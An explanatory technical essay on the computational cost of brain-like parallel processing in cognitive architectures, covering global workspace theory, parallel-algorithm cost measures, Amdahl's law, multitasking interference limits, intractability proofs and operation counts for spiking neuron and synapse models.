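# The computational cost of brain-like parallel processing in cognitive architectures

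## Cognitive architectures, parallel processing and the ways to measure cost

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for the parts of a mind and how they interact, implemented as a computer program. It combines memory, perception, decision and action in one system, to which a programmer adds the knowledge each task needs. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, counts memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces as parts of the design, none of which depends on the task. Learning can fill the memories, but it cannot alter the modules (specialised processes, each with its own state, that can run at the same time as others) or the connections between them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that there were around three hundred architectures and reviewed 84.

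Many designers want an architecture to resemble the brain, where very many processes run at once. They add modules that run simultaneously, more communication between modules, or simulated neurons, and the program usually needs more computation as a result. This matters a good deal for machine consciousness architectures, whose builders try to reproduce the functions or mechanisms that some theory ties to consciousness. How closely the parts and dynamics of their models can match those of a real brain (their biological fidelity) depends on where the extra computation comes from.

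### The cognitive cycle

An architecture runs in repeated cognitive cycles, each going from perception to the selection of an action. Laird describes the version of this cycle that Soar and ACT-R, two long-running architectures, have in common. Perception updates working memory, which holds the current situation and goals. Procedural memory, a separate store of skills, typically consists of production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. The architecture selects a single internal action from the candidates that match. That action changes working memory, which can trigger a movement, an adjustment of perception, the retrieval of a fact from long-term memory, or the next selection.

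For example, a robot's goal might be to pick up a cup. Perception writes "cup on the left" into working memory, which matches a rule for reaching left. The architecture selects that rule, and the motor module starts the arm. Perception keeps working while the arm moves, so a later cycle can correct the reach.

The modules run in parallel, independently and asynchronously, but only one internal action is selected per cycle. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) summarises a consensus among architecture builders that processing is parallel both within and across modules, while behaviour is sequential, at about 50 milliseconds per cycle in humans. Planning and other complex behaviour come from long sequences of these cycles, with no planning module. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the limit of one deliberate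 act per cycle as a serial bottleneck on top of massively parallel processes.

The 50 milliseconds is how long a cycle takes in a person. A program may take a microsecond or an hour to compute one cycle, but if it has to keep pace with a person, it must finish all the work of a cycle within 50 milliseconds. A processor that performs a billion operations per second can perform 50 million in that time, and anything a designer adds to the cycle uses some of them.

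### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory applies a similar pattern to consciousness. Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a psychological theory. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces its architecture to the artificial intelligence research groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, where many specialised programs solved a problem together by sharing a short-lived memory. Baars wanted to know how a narrow, serial stream of consciousness could arise in a nervous system that is mostly unconscious and parallel, with enormous capacity.

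His answer starts with many specialised modules that work unconsciously and in parallel. Their outputs compete for the global workspace, a shared store of small capacity, and whatever gets in is broadcast to all the modules. The theory identifies this broadcast with conscious access. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the idea with a well-known experiment in which people counting one team's passes in a ball game fail to notice a gorilla. On this account, some module may well have registered the gorilla, but the information never entered the workspace, so the viewers could not report it.

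The workspace sends its content to every module, even though most of them will have no use for it. Baars and colleagues compare this broadcast to a fire alarm, which everybody hears and interprets according to local conditions because nobody can know in advance exactly who will need to respond. That is a reasonable argument for a brain, but in a program each delivery takes computation, and designers can reduce the number of deliveries. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* also reports on a workspace inside pretrained language models (the text-predicting networks behind chatbots), where selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of full broadcast and needed less computation. A program can also have a broadcast channel and barely use it, as in the trained workspace model described in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026).

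Rosenbloom and colleagues map the global workspace onto working memory because each is the main place where modules exchange information. However, the workspace has a small capacity by definition, whereas Soar sets no limit on the size of its working memory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that some regard global workspace theory as an account of how information becomes widely available for use, which leaves open why broadcast should come with any subjective experience. Whether or not they are right, the computational cost of a workspace is the same.

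### Three meanings of "brain-like parallel processing"

Writers use "brain-like parallel processing" to mean at least three different things, and measuring the computational cost of one gives little information about the cost of the others.

Parallel processing can mean **many modules running at once**, such as vision, memory retrieval, language and motor control. Each module can be as complex as its programmer likes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list several architectures made of interconnected modules that compete and cooperate, including LIDA, which implements global workspace theory. Such a system may have only a dozen modules, and its computational cost depends on what each module does and how often the modules exchange messages.

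Brain-like parallel processing can mean **many simple neuron-like units**, as in an artificial neural network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, and the system's knowledge is spread across the connection strengths. The resemblance to biology is weak, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that designers of such architectures do not claim they are biologically plausible. The computational cost grows with the number of connections, because each one needs a multiplication and an addition whenever the network updates.

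Brain-like parallel processing can also mean **simulation of real neural dynamics**. Each unit models a biological neuron whose electrical state changes over time, often a spiking neuron, which communicates by brief, discrete pulses. The program has to compute how every neuron's state changes, so the computational cost depends on the number of connections, how much brain time the simulation covers and how detailed it is. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left large-scale brain simulations out of their survey because they considered them low-level and hard to map onto the range of abilities that other architectures model. They did include some architectures that implement models of biological neurons and aim to reproduce low-level brain processes accurately, so biological detail alone did not exclude a program.

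These features can easily occur separately. For example, a dozen rule-based modules can run in parallel in a system with no neurons, and a network of a million units may have no modules. None of these features requires a parallel computer, because a single processor can update the parts one at a time and deliver all the results before simulated time advances. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but cannot use the same methods, and that a machine's architecture constrains the time and space a computation takes. Discussions of cost go wrong when they confuse parallelism in the design with parallelism in the hardware.

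### Measures of cost

"Cost" is also ambiguous because it can mean total work or elapsed time. Total work is the number of operations a computation performs, however many processors share them. Elapsed time is how long the user waits. The two measures are nearly equivalent on one processor but can differ greatly on a thousand.

Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, relate them through a further quantity, the span, which is the longest chain of operations where each has to wait for the one before. If W is the total work, D the span, p the number of processors and T the elapsed time, then

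max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ O(W/p + D)

where the O means "up to a constant factor". The left side says that p processors cannot finish faster than a perfect division of the work allows, and that no number of processors can shorten the longest chain. The right side says that a sensible schedule comes close to both limits. With p = 1 the elapsed time is simply W, which is what a parallel design costs on a serial machine.

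Their standard example is adding up a list. The algorithm splits the list in half, adds up both halves at the same time using the same method, and then adds the two results. The total work stays proportional to the length of the list, while the span grows only with the logarithm of the length. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers, and that adding two numbers and handing a subtotal to another processor each take one step. Each processor first adds up its own share, and the processors then combine their subtotals in pairs.

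| Processors | Additions | Hand-overs | Total work | Elapsed steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,023 | 3 | 1,026 | 259 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 31 | 1,054 | 41 | 25 |
| 512 | 1,023 | 511 | 1,534 | 19 | 54 |

The number of additions is the same for any number of processors. Four processors cut the time almost to a quarter and raise the total work by 0.3 percent. With 32 processors, the total work rises by 3 percent. With 512, it rises by 50 percent, all of it from communication, and most of the processors are idle for most of the run. The parallel speed-up (the time on one processor divided by the time on many) is then only 54.

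Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the machine. The University of Washington teaches that, with enough processors, it is worth shortening the span even if the total work increases. Blelloch and colleagues put total work first because real machines usually have few processors compared with the number of operations, so the work per processor, W/p, accounts for most of the elapsed time. They add that total work still indicates how much computing capacity and power a computation needs. For an architecture with thousands of active parts on a computer with a few dozen processors, their advice seems better.

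Counting operations leaves out memory and data movement. Memory is the space needed to store the states of all the modules and the strengths of all the connections. Data movement is how much information has to travel, and how far. The table counted a hand-over the same as an addition, which understates data movement. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules in the adder circuit, while fetching them from main memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. In a general-purpose processor the ratio shrinks to about 15, but only because each instruction has such a large energy overhead. The energy also depends on where the data is. If the cores of a sixteen-chip machine each add up the numbers in their own local memory and pass on only a subtotal, the sum takes less than a two-hundredth of the energy that the same additions take when numbers and tasks are scattered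 at random across the chips. A broadcast cannot be kept local in this way.

Energy, in joules, is the power a machine draws multiplied by the time it runs, including the power drawn by idle processors. People who simulate neural tissue also report the real-time factor, which is the elapsed time divided by the span of brain time simulated. A design is tractable if its time, memory and energy all stay within available limits as it grows, so a design that runs fast enough may still be intractable because it uses too much energy.

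### Amdahl's law

Adding up a list is unusually easy to divide. Most programs contain steps that must run one after another, and Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that these steps would disappoint anyone who hoped to gain speed by connecting many computers. He observed that data-management "housekeeping" had made up about 40 percent of executed instructions for ten years, and that it appeared to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but hardly cut it to a third, so he put the ceiling at five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper has no equations. The formula that now bears his name is

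speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/p)

where s is the share of the work that must run serially and p is the number of processors. To derive it, set the time on one processor to 1. The serial share takes time s on any machine, the rest takes (1 − s)/p, and the speed-up is 1 divided by their sum. As p grows the second term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

When s is 5 percent, the speed-up is 6.9 with ten processors, 16.8 with a hundred and 19.6 with a thousand, and it cannot exceed 20 with any number. The last 900 processors raise the speed-up by only 2.8, and a machine with a thousand processors leaves about 98 percent of its capacity idle.

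In a cognitive architecture, the serial share s may come from a step in the basic design, the selection of one action per cycle or of one content for the workspace. If that step took 5 percent of a cycle's computing time and nobody found a way to divide it, no parallel machine could run the cycle more than 20 times faster. The actual share has to be measured for each program, and Amdahl's 40 percent describes the computing jobs of the 1960s. The law also doesn't explain why a design needs a lot of computation in the first place, only why adding processors fails to compensate for it, because total work stays at 1 in the formula for every value of p.

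The formula also leaves out the overhead of coordinating processors. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, because of the extra switching and the conflicts over memory.

Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), objected to the assumption that the task stays fixed. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics programs on 1,024 processors and reached speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200 for those shares. The Sandia speed-ups were higher because the group had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. With a more powerful computer, people choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part of the program grows while the serial part stays about the same size. Gustafson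 was right that people use big machines this way, but his speed-ups compare the parallel run with a hypothetical serial run of the enlarged problem. The total work has therefore risen slightly more than a thousandfold, roughly in step with the number of processors. A designer who moves an architecture to parallel hardware and uses the extra capacity for more neurons also increases the total work, and the increase comes from the added neurons.

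### Where the extra cost could come from

When a more brain-like architecture needs more computation, parallelism itself might be the reason. If so, the same modules doing the same job should need more total work when they run at the same time than when they run in turn. The example of the list of 1,024 numbers suggests that this effect is small until there are very many processors, but that may not hold for a cognitive architecture, which is far more complex than a list of numbers.

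The computational cost might instead come from designers adding more units, more messages, finer biological detail, and more synchronisation, which makes fast parts wait for slow ones. The same additions would also give a serial program a high computational cost.

Or the problem might be a mismatch with the hardware. A design with thousands of simultaneous processes is slow on a computer that runs only a few at a time, even if the total work is modest. It should speed up on a machine that can run more of them at once.

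These explanations can all be true of the same system, but each needs a different test. Running a fixed design on different numbers of processors isolates the effect of parallel execution. Adding modules, connections or detail on the same machine shows how many more computing resources the additions require. Moving an unchanged model to a different kind of machine reveals a mismatch between the model and the hardware. If an experiment changes the design and the machine together, researchers cannot tell which explanations account for the result.

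## Mathematical analysis of what grows as modules are added

Doubling the number of modules in an architecture roughly doubles the computation inside them, but it can quadruple the number of messages between them. The number of tasks the system can carry out at once may barely change. The computation needed to find a good set of modules can grow too fast for any computer to handle. All of this can be proved mathematically, without an experiment, provided the assumptions hold.

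### Counting messages

Suppose each of an architecture's n modules reads the output of every other module once per step. Each module then reads n − 1 outputs per step, so the total is n(n − 1).

Now suppose the modules communicate only through a shared store with m slots, as in a global workspace. Every module offers a candidate for every slot, which takes nm writes, and then reads every slot, which takes nm reads. The total is 2nm. With eight slots, the counts are:

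| Modules | Every module reads every other | Shared store with 8 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 160 |
| 17 | 272 | 272 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 16,000 |

Using the store takes fewer messages than direct communication when 2nm < n(n − 1), which simplifies to n > 2m + 1. With eight slots, that means more than 17 modules. An architecture with 12 modules would need 132 direct messages or 192 through the store, so saving messages is a poor reason to give it a workspace.

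The saving also depends on keeping the store small. If the designer adds a slot for every two new modules, m is n/2 and the store needs n² messages, slightly more than direct communication. Global workspace theory limits the workspace's capacity for psychological reasons, but this limit also keeps the number of messages low.

If only the winning candidates enter the store, there are m writes and nm reads, or 808 messages for 100 modules instead of 1,600. But picking the winner for each slot from n candidates takes n − 1 comparisons, whether the program goes through them in order or uses a competition tree like that of the Conscious Turing Machine, a design based on global workspace theory. If a comparison takes as much work as a message, the total is 2nm again.

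The shared store makes this saving but can carry fewer different messages at once. With direct connections, 100 modules can form 50 pairs and swap private messages in a single step, using 100 messages. A store with eight slots carries only eight different items per step, so the same exchange takes 13 steps and 20,800 reads and writes. The store is efficient when most modules need the same item, but very wasteful when each needs a different one.

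### Tasks that interfere with each other

Even if sending messages required no resources, modules may be unable to work at the same time because they share representations (the patterns of activity that stand for a colour, a word or a movement). *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri and Musslick, 2021) works out how much this limits parallel processing in a network.

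They define a task as a mapping from an input space, such as colours, to an output space, such as spoken words. Two tasks have a structural dependency if they share an input space or an output space. They have a functional dependency if a third task leads from the input of one to the output of the other. The network's capacity is the size of the largest set of tasks in which no two have either kind of dependency. In a graph where each task is a point and lines join tasks that interfere, this set is the largest group of points with no lines between them, which graph theorists call a maximum independent set.

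For example, a network might have learned four tasks:

- a: read a written word aloud (word to speech)
- b: name a colour (colour to speech)
- c: press a key for a colour (colour to hand)
- d: press a pedal for a tone (tone to foot)

| Pair | Shared space | Third task that links them | Can run together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | speech | none | no |
| b and c | colour | none | no |
| a and c | none | b | no |
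| d and any other | none | none | yes |

Tasks a and c interfere even though they have nothing in common. When the network processes a colour to press a key, the colour also activates the pathway for naming it, and its name competes with the word the network is reading. Only one of a, b and c can run at a time, but task d can run alongside any of them, so the capacity is two. Without task b the capacity would be three, so learning a fourth task has reduced the number of tasks the network can do at once.

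To test the theory, Petri and Musslick trained 400 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, fixing some connection strengths so that tasks with the same input had to share a representation. The best accuracy a network could reach dropped as soon as the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded its calculated capacity. These tasks were much simpler than what a module in a cognitive architecture does, but something similar seems to happen in people. *Is multitasking efficient?* describes the control people need to reduce conflict between two simultaneous tasks, especially when the tasks overlap in their dimensions.

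### How capacity grows

The largest set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the size of the network. That sounds encouraging, but it applies to a hand-picked combination, and in practice circumstances tend to decide which tasks need doing. Suppose t tasks come up at random, and any two of them interfere with probability q. All t can run together only if none of the t(t − 1)/2 pairs interferes, so the probability of success is approximately

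(1 − q)^(t(t − 1)/2)

If q is 0.2, two random tasks can run together 80 percent of the time, three tasks 51 percent and five tasks 11 percent. Ten tasks can run together about once in 23,000 attempts. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula. If partial success counts, attempting more tasks gets more of them done, but with diminishing returns.

A lot depends on whether q stays constant as the network grows. It does if each task interferes with a fixed share of the others. If each task interferes with a fixed number of others, say 20, then q falls from 0.2 in a network of 100 tasks to 0.02 in a network of 1,000, and the chance that ten randomly chosen tasks can run together rises to 40 percent. Petri and Musslick report that size has only a weak effect in this case, but their formula suggests that limiting the number of conflicts per task would help a good deal.

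*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) examines the fraction of tasks guaranteed to be able to run together, rather than the average fraction, in any set where no two tasks share an input or output. The paper proves that if every input and every output takes part in d tasks, the guaranteed fraction for the largest such sets shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, however the connections are arranged.

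Alon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cube. Four of its corners are inputs, the other four are outputs, and the twelve edges are tasks. Some pairs of tasks can run together. However, some sets of four edges share no corners but have another edge linking every pair, so only one of those four tasks can run at a time. Networks with more than two layers have a worse bound because pathways can cross in more places. Alon and colleagues also found that layout matters. Networks that are locally sparse, with few short loops, can guarantee that half of any sufficiently small set of tasks can run together, which is the best possible fraction.

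### The trade-off with learning

Designers could avoid interference by giving every task its own representations, but the network would then learn more slowly and generalise less well to new tasks. When tasks share representations, a network that has learned to represent colours for one task can use the same representation for the next.

Suppose a network has ten inputs and ten outputs, and has learned a task for every combination of them. It can do all 100 tasks with 20 shared representations, but only one at a time, because any two tasks either share a representation or have a third task linking them. With separate representations, it could do all 100 tasks at once, but it would need 200 representations and would have to learn each one separately. Petri and Musslick call the first design interactive parallelism and the second independent parallelism. In this case, parallelism itself requires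 extra memory and training, because tasks done simultaneously need duplicates of representations that they could share if done in turn.

The trade-off may also explain why people and architectures select one deliberate action at a time. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) argue that the purpose of control is to keep tasks with shared representations from interfering, and that serial behaviour is the result. Their mathematics makes this plausible but does not rule out the older explanation, that deliberate processing depends on a central mechanism with a small capacity. They also treat interference as symmetric and all-or-none, though they acknowledge that in the brain one task can disturb another slightly without being disturbed in return.

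### Why more processors do not rescue exponential work

Calculating a network's capacity can take an enormous amount of computation. Petri and colleagues cite a method for finding the largest independent set whose running time grows as 1.2^M, where M is the number of tasks. A processor performing a billion steps per second would finish the roughly 83 million steps for 100 tasks in a tenth of a second, but it would need 18 million years for 300 tasks. *Multitasking Capacity* (2018) adds that even approximating some versions of the capacity is hard.

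Parallel processing can't offset this kind of growth, even in a machine as parallel as the brain. Suppose a problem of size N takes 2^N steps, and the steps divide perfectly between processors that each perform a billion per second.

| N | One processor | A million processors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 90 | 39 billion years | 39,000 years |

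Increasing N by one doubles the work, so doubling the number of processors offsets only one such increase. A million processors therefore allow N to rise by only 20, since 2^20 is about a million. Keeping the time at one second for N = 90 would take about 10^18 processors. A slower system that performs a total of 1,000 steps per second in parallel would need 12 days for N = 30 and 35 millennia for N = 50 (van Rooij, 2015, *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing*).

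Messages between modules are a much milder problem. Their number grows as the square of the number of modules, and parallel hardware is a reasonable way to handle that growth. A thousand modules that all read each other exchange 999,000 messages, but if each module has its own processor, each processor handles only 999 of them.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. NP-hard problems don't necessarily need as many as 2^N steps, or even 2 to some fixed fraction of N. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports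 that an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, that takes roughly exp(N/√log N) steps. For N = 1,000, that expression is still about 10^165.

### Finding a modular architecture and running one

Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that the mind must consist of modules because no other design would be computationally tractable. According to the massive modularity thesis, all of cognition comes from specialised modules, each of which handles one kind of situation and uses only a small part of the available information. Each module's task is easy, and many modules can run in parallel.

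Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, accept that such a mind would take little computation to run, and ask how hard it would be to find. Their formal version has a set of situations, a set of possible actions, and a score for how good the actions are in each situation. Each module may read only a few bits of a situation's description. The number of modules must be well below the number of situations, because otherwise the architecture could be a huge table of answers. The problem is to find a set of modules whose average score reaches a given minimum.

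They proved that this problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for finding the modules could also be used to solve exact cover quickly. Exact cover, which was already known to be NP-hard, asks for a selection of triples from a list such that every element appears exactly once. They also proved NP-hardness for two other designs meant to be tractable. One is the adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple rules of thumb with another simple rule for choosing between them. The other is a mind that balances the quality of its decisions against the computation needed to make them.

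Classical rationality gives the reverse result. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value is intractable to run but easy to find, because its program is short. The program goes through all the combinations of actions and situations and takes the best. Rich and colleagues conclude that the tractable designs move the hard computation from the mind to evolution.

Running modules can take far less computation than working out what each one should read and do. Suppose 1,000 modules each read 10 bits of a 1,000-bit description. Together they read 10,000 bits per cycle, which is trivial. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the 10 bits for just one module, and each choice still leaves open what the module should do with them.

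A large number of options doesn't prove that a search is hard. A hundred numbered cards can lie in about 10^158 different orders, but sorting them takes only a few hundred comparisons. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) counts 2.9 × 10^198 possible toolboxes for an environment with 100 kinds of event and 10 actions, but gives a separate proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a good one, assuming P ≠ NP.

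They prove that finding a toolbox remains NP-hard even if the required success rate is low, if there are only two actions, or if a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. Adjusting an existing toolbox after each small change in the environment is also NP-hard. If each adjustment were easy, one could start with a tiny environment, add one event, situation or action at a time, and adjust the toolbox after each addition. That would solve the original problem quickly, which is impossible under the same assumption. A small change in the environment can therefore require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox.

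The problem stays NP-hard even when the toolbox contains a single rule of thumb, so the difficulty comes from fitting a design to its environment and would remain if nothing ran in parallel. The proofs concern methods that have to work for every possible environment, so they don't apply directly to a programmer who builds one architecture for a few known tasks. That programmer also does the design work only once, whereas running the architecture takes computation in every cognitive cycle.

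### Constants, sparse connections and typical cases

Proofs about growth generally leave out constants, which can matter more than the growth when there are few modules. Suppose each module performs a million operations per step on its own work and each message takes 100 operations. Twelve modules that all read each other use 13,200 operations on messages and 12 million on their own work, so messages account for about 0.1 percent of the total. Messages would take up more than half only with over 10,000 modules. The constant also matters for the 1/√d limit on simultaneous tasks. Alon and colleagues prove a version with a constant of 9, so the guaranteed fraction is at most 9/√d. With fewer than 81 tasks per input, this bound is more than 1 and has no effect. With 10,000 tasks per input, it is 9 percent.

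The count of n(n − 1) messages also assumes that every module reads from every other one. If each module reads from only k others, the count is nk, which is proportional to the number of modules for a fixed k. A thousand modules with ten sources each exchange 10,000 messages, fewer than the 16,000 they would need with an eight-slot store. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, recommend sparse dependencies as a design principle for neural networks, mainly because they expect sparsity to improve generalisation. However, the designer or the training process has to identify which connections are worth keeping.

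NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the inputs a real mind encounters may be much easier. Van Rooij suggests that an intractable theory of a mental ability may be too general, covering inputs the ability never has to handle. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* argues that polynomial time may be too strict a test for theories of cognition, and proposes fixed-parameter tractability, which allows exponential growth only in a quantity that stays small. For example, a method that takes 2^k × N steps needs only about a billion steps when k is 10 and N is a million.

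Rich and colleagues agree that unusual environments may be responsible for their results. But they reply that defenders of the adaptive toolbox should then say which environments they mean, so that somebody can check whether finding a toolbox for those environments is tractable.

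## Operation counts for neurons and synapses at different levels of detail

If a module contains simulated neurons, a designer can estimate its total computation before writing any code. The designer multiplies the number of neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) by the number of operations per update and the number of updates per second of brain time.

An operation here is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

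### Neuron models

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest spiking models. It has one equation:

dV/dt = I − k(V − V₀)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, I is the incoming current, V₀ is the resting voltage and k is the rate of the leak. Input raises V, and the leak pulls it back towards V₀. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron spikes and the program resets V.

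At each one-millisecond step of the model, the program replaces V with V + I − k(V − V₀). In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counts four operations per step for this model, plus a comparison with the threshold. Suppose the resting voltage V₀ is −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and k is 0.1. An input I of 2 millivolts per step raises V from rest to −63, then to −61.2, and the neuron spikes after 14 steps, which take 56 operations excluding the comparisons. With an input of 1.4, V levels off at −51, below the threshold, so the neuron never spikes.

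*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) gives a range of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The upper figure corresponds to running the same update every 0.1 milliseconds. The model leaves out the cell's shape and its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the membrane). With a single variable and a fixed threshold, it can't fire in bursts or gradually slow its firing under constant input, as many real neurons do. Izhikevich considers it one of the worst models to use in simulations, except for proving mathematical results, but it is still widely used in large networks because it needs so little computation.

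Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, u, which stands for the cell's recovery after activity:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bV − u)

After a spike, V drops to a value c and u rises by d. By choosing a, b, c and d, Izhikevich reproduced all 20 firing behaviours on his list, including bursts and spikes that follow the end of an inhibitory input. He counts 13 operations per millisecond. The model reproduces the pattern of spikes without representing the channels that produce it, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a drug that blocks one of them.

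The Hodgkin-Huxley model does represent the channels:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current changes direction. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation with rates that depend on V. These equations produce spikes without a reset rule. Because the program has to trace the shape of every spike, Izhikevich uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds with 120 operations each, or 1,200 operations per millisecond. That is 300 times his figure for integrate-and-fire and about 90 times that for his own model.

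The gap between the last two models may be largely due to the step size. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how small the steps must be for accurate solutions. They found that with such steps the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models need comparable amounts of computation, and that integrate-and-fire needs the least. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that such comparisons depend on the benchmark, the measure of accuracy and the implementation. The figure of 13 operations is therefore safe to use only if the firing pattern can be approximate and timing errors are acceptable.

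All these models treat the neuron as a point. A real neuron's branches, called dendrites, receive most of its input and can process some of it locally. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current flowing between neighbouring segments. If each segment needs as many operations as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, five segments need about 6,000 operations per millisecond and a thousand need about 1.2 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five segments are thought to be enough in many situations, although some models use thousands.

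Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. Typical runs cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of an ion channel's activity, and the most powerful machines reach a few microseconds, but a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Simulating even one whole neuron this way for a useful length of time seems unrealistic. The method is more useful for measuring how channels behave, which gives modellers better parameters for simpler equations.

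| Model | What it computes | What it omits | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | Bursts, adaptation, channels, shape | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and recovery | Channels, shape | 13, or hundreds to thousands for high accuracy |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and channel gates | Shape | Hundreds to over 1,000 |
| Five compartments | The same in five segments | Fine branches | About 6,000 |
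| Molecular dynamics | Atoms | Little, but only for tiny volumes and times | Far out of reach for a neuron |

### Synapses and plasticity

The simplest synapse model is a fixed weight. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight to the receiving neuron's input, which takes one operation. In a real synapse the response rises and decays over time, so many models use a curve such as the alpha function. This is proportional to t × e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the spike and τ sets how long the response lasts. If the responses add linearly, a program can keep one running total for all the synapses on a neuron that share the same τ, instead of calculating thousands of curves separately.

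That shortcut doesn't cover synapses that change with recent activity. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each synapse has a pool of resources that shrinks with each spike and recovers between spikes. More detailed models track the states of individual receptors or the diffusion of chemicals across the gap between cells, but researchers use diffusion models mostly to study single synapses.

Long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synaptic strength that underlies learning, requires more operations. A common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron spikes shortly before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. When a neuron spikes, the program then has to update its incoming synapses as well as its outgoing ones, which roughly doubles the number of synapse updates. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation mentions plasticity models that track more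 than 30 substances. At four bytes each, 30 quantities per synapse would take up 120 gigabytes for a billion synapses, compared with 4 gigabytes for a single weight per synapse.

Leaving out plasticity avoids all this, but it is a serious omission in a cognitive architecture that is supposed to learn. The roadmap compares a brain model without synaptic change to a severely confused person who can't form new memories.

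### Updating at every step or only on spikes

A network of 100,000 neurons with 10,000 synapses per neuron has 1 billion synapses. A simulation with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 10,000 steps per simulated second. If it updates every synapse at every step, it performs 10^13 synapse updates per simulated second.

If each neuron spikes once per second on average, only 10^9 synaptic events occur, where a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a part only when a spike reaches it, so it needs 10,000 times fewer synapse updates.

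The program can skip the time steps between spikes if it has a formula for their combined effect. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, if a synapse has a fraction r of its resources left, the fraction after a time t without spikes is 1 − (1 − r)e^(−t/τ), where τ is now the recovery time. If r is 0.5 and t equals τ, the fraction rises to 0.82. This single calculation replaces thousands of small updates and is more accurate.

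The neurons in this network gain nothing from the same trick. Each one receives 10,000 spikes per second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so updating it whenever a spike arrives takes just as many updates as stepping it. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap expresses the work per simulated second in two formulas:

time-stepped: c₁N/Δt + c₂FNp

event-driven: (c₁ + c₃ + c₄)FNp

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the firing rate and Δt the time step. The constants represent the work of updating a neuron (c₁), delivering a spike (c₂), predicting a neuron's next spike (c₃) and managing the queue of future spikes (c₄). Even the time-stepped formula assumes that synapses need updating only when spikes arrive. In the example, N/Δt and FNp are both 10^9. If the firing rate rises to ten spikes per second, the event-driven program performs 10^10 neuron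 updates, while the time-stepped one still performs 10^9.

A sensible compromise is to update the neurons at every time step and the synapses only when spikes occur. How much computation this saves depends on the neuron model. The following table uses one operation per synapse update and Izhikevich's operation counts for the neurons, with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Neuron model | Neurons alone | Total, synapses stepped | Total, synapses on spikes | Saving |
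|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^9 | 2,000-fold |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 84-fold |
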